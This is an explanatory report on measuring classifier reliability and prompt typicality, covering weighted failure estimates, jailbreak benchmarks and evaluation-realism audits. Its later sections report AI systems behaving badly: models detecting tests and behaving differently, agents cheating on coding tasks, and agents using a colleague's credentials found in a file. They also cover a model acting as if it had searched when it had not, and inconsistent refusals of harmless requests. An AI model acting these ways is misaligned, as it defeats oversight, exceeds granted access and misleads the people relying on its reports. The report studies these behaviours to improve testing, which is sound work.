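To know how often a classifier will fail, a tester has to weight each kind of failure by how often its inputs occur, even when all the inputs are valid. The calculation is a simple sum. Researchers have done it in full for inputs that consist of two numbers, but they can only approximate it for images, and some of the approximations could be badly wrong.

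### The operational profile

Software reliability engineers take the weights from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in use. If a tester divides the possible inputs into regions that don't overlap, the probability that the system fails on the next input is

failure probability = Σᵢ pᵢ × λᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region i, and λᵢ is the probability of failure on an input from that region. Suppose a carmaker sorts a camera's views of buses into three regions:

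| Region | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 8% |
| Views in poor light | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.0029 | 34% |
| Rare poses | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 58% |
| All views | 1.00 | | 0.0086 | 100% |

Rare poses make up only 1% of views but cause 58% of the failures. Removing every failure on ordinary views would lower the overall failure rate to 0.0079, while halving the failure rate on rare poses would lower it to 0.0061. A tester who ranked repairs by typicality alone would fix the ordinary views first, even though that would reduce failures less.

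The tester can also draw inputs at random from the profile, without dividing them into regions, and count the failures. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) notes that conclusions about reliability from such tests assume an accurate profile. Random testing also needs many labelled inputs if failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 inputs without a single failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05.

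The sum gives the failure probability for one input, which is little help in estimating the probability of failing on a whole sequence of similar inputs. If ten camera frames were independent, the chance that the classifier fails on all of them would be 0.0086^10, or about 2 in 10^21. If all ten show the same bus from nearly the same angle, the chance could be close to 0.0086.

Whether 0.0086 is acceptable depends on the rest of the system. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) work backwards from a possible accident, such as an underwater robot coming too close to a pipeline. They trace which component failures could cause it, then calculate how low the misclassification rate must be to keep the accident tolerably rare. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a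 benchmark, but warn that the data may not exist.

### A reliability model built from small cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* uses regions so small that each should have a single true label. Its main example comes from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which every input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points could stand for traffic lights, each either red or green. The method has five steps:

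1. Choose the cell size. The researchers used the smallest distance between points with different labels to estimate r, the r-separation distance, at 0.004013. They then cut the square into cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. No two known points with different labels are close enough to share a cell.
2. Estimate each cell's probability. A kernel density estimate, fitted to the dataset, gives the density at the centre of the cell. Multiplying it by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives the probability.
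3. Decide each cell's true label. A cell that contains labelled points takes their label. For an empty cell, the classifier labels random points in it, and the method treats the majority label as the true one. If new data put both labels in one cell, the method sets that cell's failure rate to 1.
4. Measure each cell's failure rate. The tester draws random points from the cell and counts how many the classifier mislabels.
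5. Multiply each cell's probability by its failure rate and add up the products.

The method also gives an upper confidence bound. If the estimates p and λ for a cell have variances Var(p) and Var(λ) and their errors are independent, then

variance of p × λ = λ² × Var(p) + p² × Var(λ) + Var(p) × Var(λ)

The method sums these variances over all cells and takes the square root to get a standard deviation. The 97.5% upper bound is the estimated failure probability plus 1.96 standard deviations. In the bus example, suppose the probability of rare poses is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and their failure rate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. These errors alone give a standard deviation of 0.0016 and a bound of 0.0117. About 89% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often rare poses occur, so testing the classifier on more of them would hardly reduce it.

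For the points in the square, the estimated failure probability was 0.004891 and the upper bound was 0.004899. (The paper lists 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound is consistent only if that figure is the standard deviation. If it were the variance, the bound would be about 0.0088.) The unweighted average of the cells' failure rates was lower, at 0.002982. Weighting raised the estimate because the classifier made most of its errors near the middle of the square, where the data were densest.

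Such a narrow bound is hard to believe, because the classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong, 3.7 times the estimate. The method assumes that the dataset represents the inputs that occur in use, so the test error is a direct estimate of the same failure probability. Results on the paper's two other artificial datasets suggest that a lack of data is part of the problem. The test error was almost ten times the estimate on the sparser dataset (8.0% compared with 0.83%), but only 1.5 times the estimate on the denser one (0.79% compared with 0.52%).

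The bound is also too narrow because it treats the errors in different cells as independent. The density estimate has a bandwidth of 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells have nearly the same density and nearly the same error. If all the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to √62,500 = 250 times as large, or about 0.001. The bound would then be about 0.007, still well below the test error.

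### Which assumptions fail for images

The classifier's vote in empty cells probably explains much of the remaining gap. If the classifier mislabels 90% of an empty cell, the wrong label wins the vote and the method records a failure rate of 10%. If it mislabels the whole cell, the recorded rate is zero. With two classes, the recorded failure rate of an empty cell cannot exceed 50%.

The paper justifies the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this is enough for the true label to win. With ten classes, a classifier could be right 30% of the time, three times as often as a random guesser, and still give the same wrong label the other 70% of the time. The assumption therefore supports the vote less well for most image datasets than for the square. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong if the classifier performs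 very badly in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label those regions. However, the vote hides the regions that a tester most needs to find.

The method also assumes that each cell has only one true label. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where Dong and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 0.1. The assumption is less safe for MNIST, where they allowed changes of up to 0.3, which could turn one digit into another.

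Within a cell, the method treats all inputs as equally likely. For images, this means that every pixel changes independently, but changes in lighting or focus affect many pixels together. Independent changes of up to 0.1 look like static, and cameras rarely produce that much static. The assumption therefore fails for most photographs, although the researchers note that a tester who knows how inputs vary in use could substitute a better distribution.

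The last assumption, that the dataset represents actual use, often fails for balanced training sets, but it may be the easiest to fix. Estimating the profile doesn't require labels, so a carmaker could fit the density to unlabelled frames from cars on the road and update it as conditions change.

### Why the grid cannot scale to images

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values. Dividing each axis into 250 parts, as in the square, would give 250^784 cells, or about 10^1,880. Cells with sides of 0.3 require only four divisions per axis, but there would still be about 10^472 of them. The 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 cells, so the classifier's own vote would label nearly every cell. Dong and colleagues expect most empty cells to stay empty forever, because few of them contain a physically possible image.

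*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* used variational autoencoders to compress MNIST images to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16. The researchers divided this smaller space into cells, kept only the most probable ones, and measured failure rates on randomly altered images from each.

| Dataset | Cells tested | Unweighted average | Weighted estimate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
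| MNIST | 170,000 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 23.8% | 23.4% | 8.5% |

For CIFAR-10, the weighted estimate is nearly three times the test error because it includes images with strong random noise. If cameras rarely produce such noise, the estimate is too high. The paper gives no confidence bound for either dataset. It suggests testing enough cells to cover 99% of the probability and cautiously assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. But then the estimate cannot fall below 1%, which is too high for many safety-critical systems.

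Dong and colleagues replaced the cells with a sample of k images from the dataset. For each image, they measured the failure rate λᵢ under random changes smaller than r, then weighted it by the image's estimated density wᵢ:

failure probability ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This makes the calculation feasible, but it appears to count frequency twice. If the dataset represents use, it already contains more images of the common kinds, so a random sample reflects the profile without weights. Suppose two regions of equal size have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and failure rates of 0.01 and 0.5. The true failure probability is 0.059. In the sample, 90% of the images come from the common region, and each has nine times the weight of an image from the rare one. The estimate is therefore (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.81 + 0.01), which is about 0.016.

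The weights would be correct if the images were spread evenly over the space. Dong and colleagues found that the weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one on MNIST, and double counting may partly explain the difference.

### Searching for failures near likely inputs

A tester with a limited budget may care more about finding failures worth repairing than about the total. Zhao and colleagues call adversarial inputs "operational" if they are relatively likely to occur in use, and outline a method for finding them. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a full tool that selects likely images as starting points, called seeds, and then searches near each one.

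To select seeds, the tool compresses the images with a variational autoencoder and estimates the density of each compressed image. It multiplies the density by a vulnerability score for how easily the classifier might fail nearby. An image counts as vulnerable if the classifier's output for it is close to its output for some image with a different label. If three images have densities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and vulnerability scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the products are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.09, so the tool starts with the second image. The tool uses the distance between outputs because measuring local robustness directly would use up the budget meant for the search. Across five datasets, the absolute correlation between this distance and measured local robustness was 0.56 to 0.79.

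The tool then makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of the seed, none farther from it than r, and improves them over many rounds by combining and mutating the best ones. At first it favours copies for which

highest probability of any wrong label − probability of the true label

is large. This difference is positive when the classifier is wrong. Once most copies cause errors, the tool also rewards similarity to the seed, and if errors become scarce again it returns to the original goal. A standard search that pursued both goals from the start lost all its failures when it put a high weight on similarity.

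The chosen seeds had between 3.5 and 12 times the estimated density of random test images. The search found failures near 68% of the MNIST seeds and about 99% or more of the seeds on the other four datasets. On MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.076, compared with 0.917 for Dola and colleagues' generator and 0.558 for a search through compressed images. Changes as large as the latter two can easily alter the true label. No people judged the images, so the claim that the tool's failures look natural depends on automatic measures of similarity.

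Against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the tool found failures near 87% of its seeds, compared with 42% for AutoAttack. But AutoAttack started from random images while the tool started from images chosen for their vulnerability, so this comparison doesn't show which search is better.

A failure near a common image may still be rare. For the chosen MNIST seeds, the average logarithm of the local failure rate was −22, so typically fewer than one in a billion random changes within the limit would cause an error. These failures add almost nothing to the weighted sum, however probable the seed is. On CIFAR-10 the average was −2.5, or a failure rate of about 8% if the logarithms are natural. Failures near those seeds could affect the total much more, if the random changes resemble those that occur in use.

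Huang and colleagues also continued training classifiers on the failures they found, then tested them on new altered images that the original classifiers had misclassified. With 5,000 training failures from their tool, accuracy on the altered SVHN house numbers rose from zero to 86.9%. Failures from a standard gradient attack raised it to 72.9%. With 50,000 failures from the tool, accuracy reached 91.3%.

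But training on the 50,000 failures lowered accuracy on ordinary house numbers from 94.9% to 80.6%. If a share q of the inputs in use are altered images like those in the test, then in the weighted sum the training removes failures on 91.3% × q of inputs and adds failures on 14.3% × (1 − q), so it helps only if q is above about 13.5%. The break-even share is about 2% with only 500 training failures, and on MNIST it is below 1% even with 50,000.

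Dong and colleagues found a similar drawback with a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and their estimates suggested that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall.

### Newer work on uncertain profiles

Some recent work uses a few broad regions instead of millions of cells and concentrates on uncertainty about their probabilities. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems built from several language models, groups inputs by features that predict difficulty and estimates each group's probability from a log of use. It fixes the total weight s of the assessor's prior belief, but not how that weight is divided among the groups. If mₖ of M logged inputs belong to group k, the group's expected probability then lies between

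mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

Suppose the carmaker's log contains 200 views of buses, of which 140 are ordinary, 58 are in poor light and 2 show rare poses. With s = 2, the expected probability of a rare pose is between 0.0099 and 0.0198. With the failure rates from the earlier table, the overall failure probability is between 0.0085 and 0.0135. This range reflects only the choice of prior belief. The true probability could lie outside it because 200 views is a small sample.

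Differences between users can matter even more. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first test 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time would see about 87% accuracy, while a user with the reverse mix would see about 59%. The profiles in the original example were also illustrative. The 2026 paper warns that records of real use can be incomplete because some important tasks are rare and users report problems selectively.

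*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) estimates false positives and false negatives separately, which is sensible when one does more harm than the other. For example, a car that mistakes a red light for green may cause a crash, while mistaking green for red usually causes only a delay. The paper also considers every prior consistent with the assessor's stated evidence and reports the least favourable result, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a convenient choice of prior.

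### Accidental and deliberate failure

All these estimates assume that nobody chooses inputs to cause failures. An attacker who could supply any of the carmaker's three kinds of view would always choose rare poses, which would raise the failure probability from 0.0086 to 0.5. An attacker who kept resubmitting one known failure, as in Goodfellow's example, would bring it close to 1. Measuring the profile carefully does not prevent this, because the attacker changes how often each input occurs.

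The objection limits what the weighted sum can estimate, but the sum is still useful because buses also overturn without any attacker. A tester can estimate accidental and deliberate failure separately, using the weighted sum for accidental failure with probabilities taken from records of use. For deliberate failure, the tester needs to state what inputs an attacker can supply, what the attacker knows about the classifier and how many attempts are possible, then measure how often the best available attack succeeds under those limits.

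Combining the two estimates requires a guess about how often attacks occur. If 0.1% of inputs come from attackers who succeed 90% of the time, the overall failure probability rises only from 0.0086 to 0.0095. But attackers may try more often once they learn that an attack works. If their share of inputs grows to 1%, the failure probability rises to 0.0175, although the classifier hasn't changed.

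The best repair can also depend on which estimate is used. The extra training on 50,000 altered house numbers would increase accidental failures in ordinary use, but it might still be worthwhile for a system under constant attack. The 91.3% accuracy on altered images isn't enough to show this, because those images were made to fool the original classifier. An attacker would search for new failures in the repaired classifier, so the tester has to do the same.

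## How can the typicality of prompts to language models be measured?

Comparing a prompt with records of what people ask language models is the most direct way to judge how typical it is of ordinary use. Some developers now build their tests from such records. Scores that use only the prompt's text, such as perplexity, mostly measure how predictable the wording is.

### What changes with text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel value can change by as little as 0.01, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Even that can reverse the meaning, as when "with" becomes "without" in a question about taking a medicine with food. Testers can measure the distance between two prompts by counting edits or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so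 that similar texts get similar lists. Neither method gives a distance below which the meaning is sure to stay the same.

Because prompts are discrete, a language model gives each exact sequence of tokens a probability instead of a density, so one objection to density models, Le Lan and Dinh's point about the choice of coordinates, does not apply.

Many prompts also have no single true label, unlike a photograph of a bus. A request for a poem, for example, has many good answers. Testers therefore usually check the response for something narrower, such as whether the model refused or broke a safety rule.

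The reference distribution is also harder to choose, because a chatbot receives ordinary questions, open requests for harmful help and deliberate attacks. A plainly worded request for help with a burglary is rare among ordinary questions but may be typical of misuse. A prompt refined over many attempts may be typical only of attacks. The same prompt can have three different typicality scores, so a tester has to state which distribution a score refers to.

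### Perplexity

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Perplexity summarises how well it predicts a whole prompt of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σₖ log p(token k | earlier tokens))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is 0.004^(−1/4), or about 4. On average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 32.

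Dividing by N makes prompts of different lengths comparable, but it can also hide a strange passage in a long prompt. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. If four of them have a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 5.5.

Some fluent prompts have a low perplexity even though hardly anyone sends them. A prompt that repeats one sentence 50 times is an extreme case, because the model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly. Image models similarly give high density to squares of one colour. But people often send prompts that are hard to predict, such as error messages, lists of part numbers and misspelt questions that mix two languages. A tester who discarded prompts with high perplexity would lose many of these.

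### Fidelity to real prompts

Perplexity also depends on what the language model learned from. GPT-2, an early model that researchers often use for this purpose, learned from web pages, which differ from questions to a chatbot. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, therefore trained GPT-2 further on real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used the adapted model to score test prompts that another model had generated for 14 categories of harmful content:

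fidelity = average over categories of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated prompts)

If the real prompts have a perplexity of 20, and the generated ones have 40 in one category and 50 in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, and the fidelity is 0.45. Hu and colleagues report scores from 0.433 to 0.553, so their generated prompts had roughly twice the perplexity of real ones under the adapted model.

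They treat a higher score as closer to real use, but this makes sense only up to a score of 1. In the example above, generated prompts with a perplexity of 10 would score 2, even though they would be much more predictable than anything in the real collection. The typical-set test avoids this problem by penalising differences in either direction.

Hu and colleagues also raised the fidelity of their generated prompts from 0.433 to 0.553 by training the generator to produce prompts with lower perplexity. But the average share of prompts that produced a harmful response fell from 56.2% to 50.9%. They used the same adapted GPT-2 to choose the training examples and to compute the final score, so the higher score doesn't show that people would find the new prompts more realistic or be more likely to send them.

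### Safety benchmarks and ordinary queries

Perplexity is calculated for one prompt at a time, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares whole sets of prompts. Kaur compared 520 prompts from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench with 9,089 opening queries drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests.

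Kaur measured similarity with weighted counts of words and phrases, and with sentence embeddings. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, while their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055.

This gap is hard to interpret because Kaur doesn't report how similar the real queries are to one another. People ask chatbots about everything from recipes to computer code, so two random queries may also have a similarity of only about 0.055. In that case, benchmark prompts would be as similar to real queries as real queries are to one another. The published figures don't rule this out. If they are average cosine similarities, the average between the two sets can't exceed the square root of the product of the averages within each set, so the similarity among queries could be as low as 0.055² / 0.19, or about 0.016.

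Kaur also used maximum mean discrepancy, which does account for the variety within each set, and sliced Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Both separated the benchmarks from the queries, at distances of 0.014 to 0.020, but the distances between the two benchmarks were about the same, at 0.014 to 0.022. The benchmarks therefore seem to differ from each other as much as they differ from ordinary traffic, which fits poorly with Kaur's description of them as partly redundant.

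Kaur also cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, which is only one part of what a deployed model receives. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. She knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and she considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

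### Moving from one distribution to another

Even a perfect benchmark score puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester assumes something about how the distribution of benchmark prompts relates to that of users' prompts. Kaur argues that the failures could all occur on kinds of prompts that the benchmark almost never includes but users often send.

Suppose prompts fall into two regions, A and B, and a model always fails in A and never in B. Region A makes up 0.1% of the benchmark's distribution but 90% of prompts in use. A benchmark of 520 independent prompts then has a 59% chance of containing none from A, in which case the model would have no failures. We could correctly conclude from this result that the model's failure rate on the benchmark's distribution is probably below 0.57%, but the model would fail on 90% of prompts in use.

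One linking assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the benchmark. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the benchmark's failure rate. If c is 10, an upper limit of 0.57% on the benchmark's failure rate gives an upper limit of 5.7% in use. In the example, c is 900, so the limit would be above 100% and useless. A tester who knows how common each region is in use could apply the weighted failure sum instead, but would still need test prompts from A to measure the failure rate there.

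### Consistency under rewording

A tester can measure a prompt's label consistency by using paraphrases as its neighbours and checking whether the refusal or answer stays the same. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) computes the share of all pairs of responses to equivalent prompts that agree. If a model answers five wordings of a question and refuses a sixth, 10 of the 15 pairs agree, which gives a score of 0.67. This score doesn't depend on which wording came first, whereas comparing the other five wordings with the original would give 0.8 if the model answered the original and 0 if it refused it.

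Language models often generate tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get different responses. If a model randomly refuses half the time regardless of wording, the responses to two wordings will both be refusals or both be answers only half the time, even though rewording has no effect. A tester should also repeat the original prompt to measure this variation.

Similar totals can also hide changes in individual responses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested 200 requests with introductions that claimed legal authority. A Llama model refused 11 requests under one wording of the claim to be a lawyer and 12 under another, so anywhere from one to 23 decisions could have changed. For another model, Apertus, rewording raised refusals from 34 to 57, so at least 23 decisions changed.

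Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied refusals on a larger scale in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals*. They took 2,000 prompts from collections of harmless requests, many of which sound risky, and generated five paraphrases of each. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the resulting prompts.

Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts anywhere in the set, rather than counting how often the decision changed within each group of paraphrases. Their confusion score combines differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity. For Mistral 7B, 40.9% of refusals scored at least 0.75, compared with 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B.

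They conclude that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent, but the score is a doubtful measure of consistency. The score rises as the refused and accepted prompts become more different, and a larger difference could justify treating them differently. The cut-off also magnifies the gap between the two models, whose average scores were 0.737 and 0.670. The share of paraphrases that change the decision would be easier to interpret.

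Paraphrases also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, because their responses tend to agree. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten wordings per group and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

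A failure that occurs with most wordings of a question will affect more users than one that requires an exact phrase, provided that people ask the question. If one prompt in 10,000 asks it and the model fails on 90% of the wordings people use, the question causes 90 failures per million prompts. If the model fails on only 1% of those wordings, the question causes one failure per million. Model-written paraphrases alone can't supply these figures because they don't show how often people ask the question or which wordings are most common.

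### Checking that the meaning was kept

A changed answer is evidence of inconsistency only if the new wording means the same as the old one. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) describes a benchmark with ten paraphrases of each query, where performance varied by up to 45% between wordings. People reviewed those paraphrases, but the paper criticises another well-known framework for not checking that rewording preserves meaning.

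Anonto and colleagues accepted a paraphrase if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's, where 1 is the maximum. This is a weak check because a prompt with the opposite meaning could pass it. For example, "How do I turn the alarm on?" and "How do I turn the alarm off?" share their topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

Human ratings can reveal differences that embeddings miss. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied reworded instructions for models that grade text. Embedding similarity averaged 0.93, but when three people rated whether pairs of prompts required the same task, their average rating was 76 out of 100. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the raters evidently didn't consider every pair fully equivalent.

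Explicit rules make the judgement easier. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tells its judge model to reject a paraphrase that adds a question or condition, or changes a key fact such as a person, place, time or number. It allows changes in style, sentence structure and word order.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to rewrite 285 questions about what to deal with first in an emergency, with instructions to keep the facts and the order of the options. Two other models then judged each pair without seeing each other's verdict, which left 262 questions. The researchers inspected 50 of the rewrites and found no changes in meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the rewrites could still have changed meaning, at 95% confidence. Across four models, the accepted paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the answers.

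### Tests built from real conversations

Developers with records of past conversations can avoid many of these problems by sampling prompts directly from them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers pick a random user message from these records, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, the share of bad responses needs no further weighting.

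Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared predictions from a random sample with what happened after release, and with predictions from difficult prompts, which were real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The difficult prompts gave predictions only for disallowed content, such as sexual material, where they were right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the random sample.

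Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and fewer to changes in what people asked.

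The sample also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A random sample can miss rare failures too. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. People may also use a more capable model for tasks that no past conversation contains.

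Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were correct about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance, even though the data were old and came from volunteers.

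Some benchmarks use real conversations for only part of their prompts. *TRACE* (2026) takes its safe prompts from WildChat but its unsafe ones from an existing test set. It can therefore provide some evidence about ordinary use, but not about how people misuse models in practice.

### Scores for realism

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so an atypical prompt can change how often the model fails. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its judgements.

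A detector can also score better by using differences between test and real conversations that have nothing to do with testing. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 98 of the 413 test conversations involve coding agents, compared with 145 of the 333 real ones. A judge that labeled every chat a test and every coding session real would be right 62% of the time, so results for chats and coding sessions are best reported separately.

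The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge model, given one test transcript and one real transcript, picks the test transcript as more realistic. It should be about 50% if the judge can't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used this score for automated audits, in which an auditing model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. They gave the auditing model real code and instructions to work with.

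In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditing model revise each step in response to criticism from another copy of the tested model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real coding sessions partway through and let an auditing model continue them. The table shows the win rates with and without each change.

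| Study | Change to the audit | Model tested | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Real code and instructions | Average | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Repeated revision | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Repeated revision | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Repeated revision | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Repeated revision | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
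| Lim and Neo | Start from a real session | Average of three | 29% | 42% |

Only the figures within a row are comparable, because the scenarios differed between studies, Ahlqvist and colleagues used each tested model as its own judge, and Lim and Neo used a different set of real transcripts. According to the blog post *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, judges also favoured test transcripts when they saw them second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Testers can reduce this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

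Lim and Neo's result looks the strongest. They also measured how often the judge preferred the original real sessions to other real sessions, which is the kind of baseline Kaur's comparison lacks. The rate was 43%, almost the same as for their audits. But each audit transcript begins with part of the real session, so the judge may have based its choice mostly on that part. Consistent with this, 92% of the variation in win rates was between sessions, and the added scenario and the tested model made very little difference. The comparison also used only ten sessions, although the full study ran 900 audits on 100 sessions.

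More realistic audits don't always produce different behaviour. In Kissane and colleagues' study, the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. After revising their audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues found more worrying behaviour in three of their four models and less in GPT-5.5. The revised audits also tended to drift away from the situation they were meant to test, so some of the added realism came from testing that situation less closely.

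A realistic transcript can still describe a rare situation. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a coding agent can't log in with its own credentials and finds a colleague's valid ones in a nearby file. A judge may find this believable without knowing how often it happens. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of these audits. To estimate how often agents would do this in real use, a tester would have to multiply that rate by how often they encounter such a file, which only records of real sessions can show.

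## What does each measure cost to compute?

The slowest typicality measures take millions of times more computing time than the fastest. Computing the logit margins of 10,000 small images takes a few seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Feldman and Zhang needed about 16,000 GPU-hours to train the 4,000 models behind their memorisation scores for CIFAR-100. But training is done only once, while other computations must be repeated for every input, so the best choice depends partly on how many inputs a tester has to score.

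The table lists the two kinds of computation separately and assumes the tester already has a trained classifier. A model evaluation is one forward pass, in which a network processes one input once.

| Measure | One-off training runs | Model evaluations per input | Extra data | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or logit margin | None | 1 | None | None |
| Label consistency, six changes | None | 7 | None | Checking that the changes preserve labels |
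| Label consistency, rare label changes | None | About 3,000 | None | The same check |
| Adversarial distance | None | Hundreds or thousands | None | None |
| Escape noise (APEX) | None | 1,000 per noise level | None | None |
| Kernel density on pixels | None | None, but a comparison with every training input | Training inputs | None |
| Learned density model | 1 | 1 for a flow, more for some other models | Training inputs | None |
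| Autoencoder as validator | 1 | 1 | Training inputs, sometimes known anomalies | None |
| C-score | About 500 to 18,000 | 1 per trained model | Labelled training set | A true label per input |
| Human judgement of validity | None | None | None | At least two judgements per input |
| Weighting by expected use | Often 1, for a density model | Enough to measure failure rates | Records of use | True labels for tested inputs |
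| Perplexity of a prompt | None, or 1 to adapt the language model | 1 | Real prompts, if adapting the model | None |

### A budget for 10,000 images

The logit margin takes one pass per image, or 10,000 in total. Label consistency with six changes takes 70,000, because the classifier has to process each original and its six altered copies. Kalita and Singh measured slowdowns of more than sevenfold on a laptop GPU: 7.9 times for VGG-16 and 15.2 times for MobileNetV2. Altering the images also takes time, which probably matters more for a small, fast network like MobileNetV2.

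Rare label changes take much more computation to find. If noise changes an image's label in one copy out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing a change. For 10,000 images, that is 30 million passes. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 380,000 copies per image, or 3.8 billion passes.

An attack also needs backward passes, which compute how each pixel affects the output. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each attack step takes about as much as three forward passes. A ten-step attack on 10,000 images would therefore take as much compute as 300,000 forward passes. Carlini and colleagues instead used an optimisation method that finds smaller changes and so measures the distance to the decision boundary more accurately. They report that it is 10 to 100 times slower on average than the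 simpler attack in earlier work. If the simpler attack takes ten steps, the optimisation takes as much compute as 3 to 30 million forward passes.

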